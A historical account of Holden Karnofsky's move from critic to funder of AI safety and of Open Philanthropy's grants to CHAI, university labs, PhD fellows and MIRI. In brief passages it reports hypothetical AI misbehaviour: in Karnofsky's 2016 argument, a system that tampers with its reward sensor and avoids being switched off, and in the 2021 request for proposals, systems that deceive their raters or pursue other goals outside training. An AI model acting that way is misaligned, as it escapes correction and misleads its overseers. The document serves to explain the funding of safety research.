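# Holden Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy's grants to build technical AI safety research

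## Why Karnofsky chose to build a research field, and how grants were decided

Holden Karnofsky, an American grantmaker, co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. From 2016, Open Philanthropy made a long series of grants for technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. Only a few small groups worked on the subject at the start. Karnofsky wanted it to become a research field with its own professors, students, institutions and meetings. Giving money for this purpose is usually called field-building.

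Most of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants came from Good Ventures, the foundation of a couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, a colleague at a hedge fund, had started GiveWell after failing to find out which charities would do the most with the two men's own donations. A few years later they met Tuna and Moskovitz, who had the same question about billions of dollars, as Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*. In 2011 GiveWell announced a project for riskier giving, which became Open Philanthropy. While GiveWell looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, Open Philanthropy took nearly the opposite approach, which Karnofsky called hits-based giving. It accepted that many grants would fail, because a few large successes could justify the whole.

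### From critic to funder

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007 from admirers of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Writing for GiveWell (2010), he agreed that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think donating to the Institute was a good use of money.

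Two years later, Karnofsky (2012) gave his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Institute hoped to work out, in theory and in advance, a goal that a vastly superhuman machine could safely pursue. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory, since nobody could test it before switching the machine on. He thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but does not drive the car. He argued that a very powerful AI might work as a similar "tool" instead of as an "agent" that carries out whichever action scores highest. He also doubted that the Institute was a competent organisation.

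All of these objections rested on one assumption, which Karnofsky described in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had supposed that any really important topic has a community of experts somewhere. Since hardly any experts endorsed MIRI, he inferred that they probably had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to publish them.

Between 2013 and 2015 he stopped believing this. He moved to San Francisco and met people who worked on machine learning. He gathered from them that most of their colleagues had no particular rebuttal, and either took no interest in the subject or feared looking unserious. Then in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as MIRI with more care. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it drew a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream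 AI researcher, publicly agreed that aligning a machine's values with human ones was a problem. None of the researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky saw used his distinction between tools and agents. His own confidence in it was falling anyway, because reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results) made agents look easier to build than transparent tools. Reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 finally convinced him.

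Much of this rests on Karnofsky having met no good rebuttal, which is weaker evidence than a field examining the argument and accepting it. He was careful about this, and did not read the open letter that followed the conference as an endorsement of Bostrom's book. He did conclude that no academic field had the relevant expertise. A funder who believes that has to help produce experts, because it cannot simply find them.

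### The argument of May 2016

Karnofsky made his public case in two blog posts in May 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), published on 6 May, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could lack many human abilities and still meet this definition, for instance by doing the work of scientists in one decisive area.

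Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. Surveys of experts also supported it. In the one he thought most useful, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2024. But he suspected that people answered such surveys without much thought, and he relied more on long discussions with three technical advisors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other researchers had listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list was not obviously long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought it a real possibility that one to three further advances as general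 as deep learning would be enough. Taken together, the group's own estimates came to 10% or higher.

In 2012 Karnofsky had rejected the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify giving to MIRI, and he was careful to show that he was not now making it himself. His 10% estimate would have been lower if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied. He gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

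Karnofsky did not expect outsiders to find the estimate very convincing, because the three advisors were early in their careers and close friends of his, and most of the conversations went unrecorded. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, who ran Open Philanthropy after him, recalled that the estimate "felt very bold at the time" (Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*), but they counted it among early views that had come to look accurate or even conservative.

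Karnofsky argued for spending money in the companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He assessed AI risk against the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause.

Karnofsky expected AI to do good on the whole, but he saw two ways it could cause a global catastrophe. People might misuse it, or a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways that its makers had not foreseen and could not easily detect. For example, a clever enough system trained to maximise a reward signal could get the most reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoiding being switched off. This behaviour might appear only in a sophisticated system with wide access to the world, so the system could pass its tests and look safe. Karnofsky's rough impression was that such accidents were not very likely overall, but he thought the stakes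 were high enough to make the cause an outlier in importance, even after discounting for a 10% chance that it would matter within 20 years.

Research on the catastrophic risks of AI was neglected, although AI research as a whole was large and well funded. The people who studied these risks mostly belonged to a few organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and they had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Academic culture offered machine learning researchers few rewards for working on the risks. The only other large private donor Karnofsky knew of was Elon Musk, who was by then busy with the newly founded OpenAI.

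Karnofsky's biggest reservation about AI safety research had long been its tractability. He had once thought that future AI methods would differ so much from current ones that early work would be wasted. He changed his mind partly because, if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, the methods of 2016 might still be in use when it did. His advisors had also shown him problems that people could start on at once, such as getting a system to learn what humans value or to notice when a situation is unlike its training.

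He also argued that the funding would be worthwhile even if every early result proved useless, because the researchers would still be there years later, when the real systems arrived, with technical training and long practice in thinking about the risks. He believed that foundations are unusually well placed to give slow and steady support while a field grows. This argument explains the shape of the later grants, and it is fairly robust because it holds even if a funder is wrong about which problems matter. A funder still had to judge quality, however, since Karnofsky noted that the field would grow best if the people in it were doing "good and plausibly useful work".

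### What could go wrong

Karnofsky listed his reservations in the same post. He worried about an echo chamber, because his closest advisors and the effective altruism community tended to reinforce the view that the cause mattered. He tried to counter this mainly by seeking other opinions. In the months before the post, Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations with AI and machine learning researchers it did not already know well, looking especially for sceptics, and got 25. About three quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior people in private laboratories. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, and he met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected.

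The conversations were a modest check, because most of the researchers had never spent much time on the subject. A few prominent people whom Karnofsky expected to be sceptical declined to talk, so the 25 who did talk probably leaned in his favour. He said only that the conversations had moved him slightly towards the cause.

Karnofsky also considered that the work might be futile, because the technology was distant and little was known about it. He answered with the same argument about people and institutions, and noted that philanthropists had often backed causes whose results took decades to show. Bad publicity worried him more, because a funder could do harm by causing it. Talk of AI catastrophe had already produced some lurid press coverage. More of it could lead to premature regulation, which Karnofsky then thought would be unhelpful or worse, and could turn researchers against the subject.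 He proposed to keep acknowledging the benefits of AI, and to consult widely before committing to large grants, including with leading researchers and the people most worried about risk.

Karnofsky had no real answer to two further doubts, that the AI laboratories might do all the necessary work themselves and that catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent. He thought a philanthropist in his position should be willing to take that chance. In the short term he was risking staff time more than money, because few grants were ready to be made and Open Philanthropy was shorter of senior staff than of funds.

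### Professors, students and workshops

Daniel Dewey, whom Open Philanthropy had hired to run its work on AI risk, was responsible for turning this into a programme. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, and at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to an effective altruism audience, Dewey (2017) compared two possible worlds. In one, transformative AI comes as a surprise and hardly anyone has spent a career on its dangers. In the other, a profession devoted to those dangers has existed for years, and its members have been criticising one another's work. He thought good outcomes were much more likely in the second.

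Machine learning departments already had people with the right skills, so the obstacle was coordination, which Dewey compared to a chicken-and-egg problem. A student who wants to work on safety needs a professor willing to supervise the thesis. A professor is unlikely to take up the subject without interested students, and both need workshops where people can agree on which questions matter. Conferences count for more than journals in machine learning, so a workshop at a major conference also helps a new topic gain standing. Funding only one of these would achieve little without the others, so Open Philanthropy set out to fund them all. By 2017 it had made large grants to senior academics, including one for Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It had also held its own workshop for current and potential grantees and was planning a fellowship for PhD students.

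Dewey argued that building an academic field was among the best options even if time was short. PhD students in machine learning already had most of the necessary skills, he reasoned, so the quickest way to get a new safety expert was to interest one of them now. He reported that Open Philanthropy increasingly judged its AI work by whether it would be useful if human-level AI came within about 20 years. His argument is convincing for a horizon of that length, but less so for one of five years, which is about as long as a doctorate takes in the United States.

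Dewey also gave a more practical reason for building a field, which was that a funder can measure its progress by counting the people who work in it. Nobody can rerun history to see which intervention helped. He admitted that growth might be the wrong target. He was not troubled by the possibility that the field would grow and alignment would then prove easy, which he said "seems pretty good". He did not think Open Philanthropy had good ways to slow AI down when so much money was going into speeding it up.

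### How a grant was decided

Open Philanthropy first funded technical safety research before it had a programme in the field. In the first half of 2015, the Future of Life Institute issued a public request for research proposals, with Musk as the main donor. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. A panel of experts chose the winners, and Karnofsky later wrote that he would not have taken part if non-technical staff had chosen them.

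Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives an unusually frank account of what the grant achieved. The call funded 37 projects. About eight of them had been below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, so they are the best guess at what the grant added. Judging by first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well. Amodei, who sat on the panel, had argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. The Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, but Open Philanthropy claimed only a small share of the credit because the call would have gone ahead without its money. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, thought it was worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. The favourable parts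 of the review deserve some caution because Dewey, one of the two people whose judgements it relied on, had helped the Institute run the call, and the Institute's staff read the text before publication.

The review also contained a warning for anyone building a field with grants. Some academics seemed to describe their proposals in the language of AI safety and then do the research they would have done anyway, and a headcount of the field would include them.

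Dewey's approach to professors partly addressed this problem. He called the grants "relationship-based". Before a large award, he might recommend a small planning grant. He also talked at length with the professor and the students about where their interests overlapped with Open Philanthropy's, because he found its priorities a little unusual and hard to convey on paper.

A staff member called the grant investigator first examined the case for a grant. Technical advisors helped judge which research problems were promising and which researchers were good. If the investigator recommended the grant, Karnofsky and Tuna both had to approve it. Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that Open Philanthropy called a grant "recommended" once all of this had happened. Due diligence and a written agreement came afterwards, and months often passed before an announcement.

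Open Philanthropy deliberately left grant decisions to very few people. Karnofsky wrote that the process gave major weight to key individuals, including himself, and he compared the organisation to a hedge fund or venture capital firm, where the leaders' view of the world should shape the investments. Having so few decision-makers let the organisation back an idea that a larger committee might have found too strange. It also meant that the echo chamber he worried about could directly influence the grants, since the advisors who had shaped his view of AI were also advising on them.

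### Who was in charge, and when

Dewey led the technical programme at first and was the only person working on it full-time. Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Helen Toner gave it part of their time. Ajeya Cotra, who later took over the programme, described what happened next in an October 2023 forum post, *New roles on my team*. Catherine Olsson had joined by around 2019, and by 2020 or 2021 Beckstead was managing Olsson, Dewey and, for half of her time, Asya Bergal. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left in 2021. For a while nobody was in overall charge. Karnofsky handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones. Cotra began making grants in the autumn of 2022 and spent her first months on emergency funding for groups that had lost money in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She was running a more normal programme from late January 2023.

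Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's executive director and later its chief executive. In mid-2021, Berger became co-chief executive. Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Berger took global health, animal welfare and other causes with more measurable results, while he kept AI and biosecurity. On 8 March 2023, Karnofsky began a leave of absence to work on safety standards for AI companies. He had written in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he might be more useful to AI safety working on it directly than as a grantmaker. That July, he announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that he would return as director of AI strategy rather than as co-chief executive.

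Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy on 29 April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Berger (2024) announced the move the same day in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky explained that he no longer had much to do with grants and didn't want anyone to think he did, particularly because he was married to the president of a major AI company. His wife is Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, whose brother Dario Amodei, Karnofsky's former advisor, is its chief executive. Karnofsky kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky*. He works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Holden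 Karnofsky*.

March 2023, a year before Karnofsky formally left, is therefore the most important date for judging his grantmaking. He helped approve the technical safety grants of the early years and personally handled the largest ones in 2021 and 2022. Berger and Cotra are mainly responsible for the later grants.

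## University grants: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, professors and PhD fellows

In August 2016, three months after Karnofsky published his case for the cause, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the center. Seven other professors joined him, three at Berkeley and four at Cornell and Michigan.

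### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for wanting a centre. Researchers who were curious about AI safety would have somewhere to discuss and learn about it, and some might then make it their career. Those already working on safety could spend more time on it and do better research. A well-funded centre at a major university would also help make the subject a normal part of machine learning. Staff were studying how philanthropists had built earlier fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. They also thought highly of Russell, who seemed more focused on the risks that worried them than any other comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of.

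Most of the research topics they listed concerned human values. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what people want by observing what they do. CHAI might extend this to learning from other sources, such as text and video. Another was how to give a machine goals that involve loosely defined words like "health" and "death". The centre might also study how to infer people's values when people are inconsistent and cannot think everything through, and how to trade off the interests of different people.

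The grant was worth about $1.1 million a year. Russell expected to spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in the first year if he could raise it, and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy was therefore offering between 56% and 74% of the first year's budget. Russell had other money, including about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had already committed most of it or soon would. He did not plan to announce a centre of this kind without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. This is fairly strong evidence that the grant had a counterfactual effect, meaning that things would have gone differently without it. The evidence is not conclusive, because Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten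 years, and Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the answer.

In a forecast recorded with the grant, staff gave a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisors would consider CHAI's reputation in the field reasonably good. To spend that much, CHAI would have needed nearly $900,000 a year from other sources, which may be why staff put the chance no higher than 50%.

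Open Philanthropy did not add the forecast's outcome to its account of the grant. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky reported that staff had completed an internal review of the AI grants and might later publish a summary, but that review came too early to settle a forecast for August 2018. The best available evidence is that Open Philanthropy kept funding CHAI. In 2019 it added $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2019). In January 2021 it renewed the main grant for another five years, with Nick Beckstead as grant investigator. Open Philanthropy now puts the renewal at $11,955,246, a figure it updated in April 2024. This is about $2.4 million a year, more than double the original rate. The renewal shows that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but not that CHAI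 had met the forecast's terms on time.

Open Philanthropy also funded CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university researchers. It gave the non-profit $705,000 for continued work with CHAI, including a year's support for machine learning researchers the non-profit had hired. A later grant of $1,050,000 paid for stipends, software and computing for CHAI's interns, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*. These five grants total about $19.5 million.

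Some of CHAI's trainees later became Open Philanthropy PhD fellows. Of the eleven students chosen in 2022, Cynthia Chen and Lauro Langosco had been interns at CHAI, Erik Jenner had worked with the centre on reward learning, and Cassidy Laidlaw was a student of Russell and his CHAI colleague Anca Dragan. This suggests that CHAI was bringing newcomers into the field, as Open Philanthropy had hoped. However, their selection is not independent evidence of their quality, because Open Philanthropy also funded CHAI.

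### Professors and their laboratories

CHAI was a new institution, but most of the professors Open Philanthropy supported already had successful laboratories. Open Philanthropy was trying to persuade them to spend part of their time on safety and to involve their students.

The largest of these grants in 2017 went to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, where Yoshua Bengio led one of the world's best deep learning groups. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a grant of $2.4 million over four years, with $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. The institute was already fairly well funded. Open Philanthropy's staff asked the professors how much more they could usefully spend on safety each year and gave them that amount. The grant's main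 attraction was that many of the most talented people in machine learning passed through Bengio's laboratory on their way to other universities and companies.

Some of the technical advisors had reservations about Bengio's research plan. Open Philanthropy was not very worried, because it expected researchers in a new field to disagree about what was promising, and it left him free to change direction. But it decided in advance that it would probably not renew the grant when it ended in 2020 if Bengio was using half or more of the money for research that Open Philanthropy did not find particularly promising. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute another $2 million over two years for safety research, without mentioning this condition.

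Percy Liang at Stanford received a $25,000 planning grant in March 2017, which paid for the time he spent discussing a larger one. In July, Open Philanthropy recommended the larger grant, of $1,337,600 over four years. Liang planned to spend about a fifth of his research time on the work, and the money also supported about three graduate students. His proposed topics included defending systems against inputs designed to fool them and getting systems to recognise what they do not know. He thought researchers could test progress on these problems by experiment, but would find it much harder to tell whether the results reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

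The same year, Open Philanthropy provided $1,450,016 for a four-year project at Berkeley by Sergey Levine and Dragan, who was also involved in another of its large Berkeley grants. The two professors each agreed to spend about a fifth of their time on the project, working with four graduate students. They planned to study how robots misbehave, subtly or obviously, when their designers specify the wrong objective.

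Jacob Steinhardt, one of the three advisors Karnofsky had relied on most in 2016, later became a professor at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy gave $1,111,000 over three years for students in his group. He was a natural choice because the field had so few qualified people, but the grant also meant that Open Philanthropy was funding the group of someone who had advised it.

Open Philanthropy sometimes made a grant mainly because of one student. It gave $100,000 to Dan Boneh's group at Stanford largely because it thought very highly of Florian Tramer, a PhD student there who worked on the security of machine learning systems.

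### The cost of personal contact

Dewey talked with professors at length to explain Open Philanthropy's unusual priorities, and these talks also gave the professors a chance to change his mind. Liang once persuaded him that a line of research he had doubted was likely to be useful. A fixed research plan agreed at the start would have left less room for such changes of mind.

Dewey tried the same approach with a group at a workshop where Open Philanthropy asked grantees and potential grantees to give talks on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. He was pleased with how quickly they took up the subject. He said their ideas were close to their existing work but came from an angle nearer to what alignment might require. A sceptic could say these academics were finding new reasons to do their old research, which was the worry that came out of the Future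 of Life Institute grants. Regular conversations gave Dewey some chance of telling whether this was happening.

The grants took a lot of staff time. Staff planned an in-depth talk with Liang every six months, or about eight over the life of the grant, and less formal talks as often as monthly. For the Montreal grant, they planned a visit of several days, a conversation after six months and another every year. Dewey was the only person working full-time on the programme when he took on these commitments, and each new professor added to them.

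The shortage of staff continued after Dewey's time. Peter Favaloro, who later worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that a lack of grantmakers had held back its giving in the area. He added that when staff had looked for good opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

### The 2021 request for proposals

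In late 2021 Open Philanthropy tried a method that depended much less on personal contact. It published a request for proposals, open to anyone, for research on alignment using deep learning. It offered up to $1 million per project for up to two years.

Beckstead and Asya Bergal explained what worried them. People train AI systems partly by rating their behaviour, but the behaviour of an advanced system might be too complicated for people to rate well. The system might also learn to deceive the people judging it. Or it could behave well throughout training and then pursue some other goal in circumstances that the training had not covered. They asked for work in four areas:

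- measuring and forecasting such risks;
- improving the feedback that people give to AI systems;
- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a neural network;
- making systems truthful and honest.

Applicants had two to five pages to describe the project's steps, what they hoped to learn, and how this would reduce the risks. Staff wanted most of the space to go to the steps and what applicants hoped to learn, but promised to examine the argument about risk critically. This was an easy way to check for researchers who had merely borrowed the vocabulary of safety. Instead of having regular conversations with staff, grantees had to send a three-page progress report every six months. The grants were not renewable, although Open Philanthropy might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for more.

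Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients at 21 institutions, nearly all of them universities. The grants totaled $16,604,737 by May 2025, up from $14,459,002 in an earlier version of Open Philanthropy's page of the same title (2022). Fifteen of the 24 recipients worked on truthful AI or human feedback, and only two worked on measuring and forecasting risks. One of those two was Michael Wellman, a member of CHAI from the beginning.

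A single round thus reached far more laboratories than Dewey could have visited, but staff learned less about each one. The change probably also suited a short-staffed team.

### The AI Fellowship

At first Open Philanthropy supported students mainly through their professors. From 2018 it also paid some of them directly, through the Open Phil AI Fellowship. By 2020 a fellow received tuition and fees, $40,000 a year to live on, and $10,000 for research expenses through the fifth year of the PhD. The fellowship was open to full-time students in any country and to "any research topic within AI", according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020).

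Dewey was the grant investigator for the first class. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) lists what he was looking for: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of research. Open Philanthropy suggested topics in reward learning, reliability and interpretability, but encouraged applications on others because it wanted excellent researchers to decide for themselves what would be most valuable. It also planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year.

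| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not published | $1,840,000 |

On these figures, the fellowship supported 40 people for about $8.7 million, less than half of what CHAI received. The numbers for 2021 are probably wrong. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) gives the number of fellows as four but includes five biographies, while Good Ventures lists five fellows and $1.3 million. Using Good Ventures' numbers, the totals are 41 fellows and about $9 million. Either way, the average is roughly $220,000 per fellow. All the costs are estimates, because tuition and exchange rates could change. The 2022 figure looks low for eleven people, partly because the Future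 of Life Institute paid half the costs of five of them, as Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) explains.

The fellowship received more than 1,100 applications for about 30 places in its first four classes, though some students may have applied more than once. Applications rose from about 175 for the 2019 class to more than 380 a year later, which suggests that the fellowship was becoming better known.

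The first class of PhD fellows worked on a wide range of problems. Noam Brown had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Chris Maddison was a founding member of the project that produced the Go-playing system AlphaGo. Aditi Raghunathan wanted to make machine learning provably reliable, and Felix Berkenkamp studied how robots could learn safely. Jon Gauthier built models of how people learn language, Michael Janner wanted machines to solve problems as flexibly as humans do, and Ruth Fong tried to understand what neural networks represent.

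At least two of the seven went on to help train or fund others. Open Philanthropy says that by 2020 Maddison was co-supervising Dami Choi, a PhD student at the University of Toronto who became a fellow herself that year. Fong was at Princeton by 2022, when she won money for interpretability research through the request for proposals. These cases are encouraging, but they are little evidence of whether the fellowship caused either career, since both students were already doing very well when Dewey chose them.

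The fellowship also overlapped with the grants to professors. Seven fellows across the five classes were students of Liang, Steinhardt or Dragan. This fits Dewey's plan to fund professors and students together, and it means Open Philanthropy sometimes supported the same small group twice.

### Were uncommitted students good value?

The breadth of the fellowship led to a dispute on an online forum. One writer cited the Open Phil fellows as a precedent for funders to offer many more scholarships to PhD students interested in AI safety. The writer argued that if funders thought this small group worth supporting, they should also support the larger pool of safety-minded students, because that pool was not much weaker on average.

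Catherine Olsson, who worked on the programme, replied that the fellows were mostly not early-career safety researchers. She also disputed the claim about quality, because a small, carefully chosen group may be much stronger than the group it was drawn from. The writer answered that if the fellows were not expected to work on safety, the reason for funding them must be quite different. Olsson had said from the start that she was not giving the full case for the fellowship.

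The argument for these fellowships must be that it is worth winning over strong researchers before they commit to a field. A student who already plans to work on safety may do so without a fellowship, but a gifted student who has never seriously considered it might take it up after a few years among people who have. Such students could also make safety, a marginal subject, more respected in their departments.

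But the fellows were free to ignore safety, and some had interests that might do more to speed up AI than to make it safer. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019), Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Jared Quincy Davis, a 2021 fellow, hoped that advances in AI would accelerate technological progress. Not every fellow needed the money to do a PhD, either. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, invited students who already had funding to apply if they liked the programme's mission and community. The difference the fellowship made to these students depended almost entirely on whether the community changed what they worked on.

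Open Philanthropy could have learned something about how much the fellowships helped by following the careers of the fellows and of the applicants it narrowly turned down. A list of successful fellows doesn't show this, because the selection was so strict that most of them would probably have succeeded anyway.

Later fellows were closer to the field when they started. None of the seven biographies from 2018 mentions aligning AI with human values or intentions, but six of the eleven from 2022 do. Part of the change may be that "alignment" had become a more common term. Still, Olsson's description fits the 2018 class better than the 2022 class.

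Open Philanthropy chose no further classes after 2022, and it does not seem to have explained publicly why. Staffing is a plausible reason. Dewey had investigated the first four classes, with Olsson's help in 2020, and both left in 2021, so Bergal sent out the last call for applications. Open Philanthropy (2022) gave Dewey $175,000 to continue a website about the risks of AI and to develop proposals for safety experiments.

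The closest substitute came from the Future of Life Institute, whose fellowships began in 2021. Its Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship is for students who plan to work on AI existential safety, or who already do and lack funding, so it supports the committed students the forum writer had in mind. The institute took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme. Open Philanthropy made more use of open calls. In 2025, after Karnofsky had left, it announced that it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research, funding anything from access to AI models to the founding of new research organisations.

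## Grants to independent safety organisations

Most of the professors Open Philanthropy funded spent only part of their research time on safety. An independent non-profit could have its whole staff work on it. Its researchers did not have to teach, or choose problems that would get papers into conferences or help them win tenure. Some of these organisations already existed and could use money at once. Karnofsky called such grants "shovel-ready", and in 2016 Open Philanthropy focused on them and on making room for safety research in universities.

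In exchange, the funder gave up a good deal of outside review. A university has usually vetted a professor before a foundation funds them, and journals, conferences and rival laboratories judge the results. An organisation outside academia may have few peers who understand its work. If one foundation also pays most of its bills, that foundation's opinion is nearly the only one that counts. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to provide more than half of any organisation's budget unless it felt well placed to be the only one holding that organisation to account.

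### MIRI

The first of these organisations was MIRI, which Karnofsky had criticised at length in 2012. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) dates the first grant to August 2016, the same month as CHAI's. The grant was for $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's yearly budget, and MIRI (2016) announced it as its largest to date.

MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical and did not fit neatly into any academic subfield, so Open Philanthropy had to organise its own review. Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI for five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving a sensible probability to a mathematical statement when checking it would take too much computation. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs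 like itself.

Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took part as technical advisors. Two of them read each of the four results MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research might make advanced AI safer. Then the staff and advisors met for a day to compare their impressions.

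The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unremarkable, although the one who read the paper on self-reasoning programs thought few computer scientists could have written it. The advisors thought the five results together looked like one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student with no supervisor. They also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the possibility that had persuaded Karnofsky to fund the cause.

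There were reasons to distrust the verdict. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to learn what an extra researcher would add and partly to avoid papers that Christiano might have helped to write, so the sample may not have shown MIRI at its best. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work. That may have been true, but it meant that a bad review would be little evidence against MIRI. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisors, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

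Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still gave a smaller sum, partly because its assessment might be wrong and few other funders would support such unusual work. MIRI was also more pessimistic than most researchers about standard approaches to safety, and Open Philanthropy thought the field needed some people looking for ways those approaches could fail. MIRI had been writing in depth about the problem of giving machines the right values since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this work. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

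These were mostly reasons to value MIRI for something other than its current research. Open Philanthropy even had doubts about MIRI's influence on the field, because it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put some mainstream researchers off the subject. It saw a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that it thought would signal its attitude accurately.

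### How MIRI's grants grew

Open Philanthropy recommended its next grant to MIRI in October 2017, sooner than planned. The grant was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that an unnamed machine learning researcher, generally regarded in the field as outstanding, had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for handling logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's research. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

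Logical induction was the one result that the outside academics had not reviewed in 2016, because MIRI had not yet written it up, so the new review filled a gap. It was still one person's opinion, and the advisors' views on balance left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But Open Philanthropy was now more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder looking for a few large successes can reasonably act on that, but almost any unusual research group with one distinguished admirer could make a similar case.

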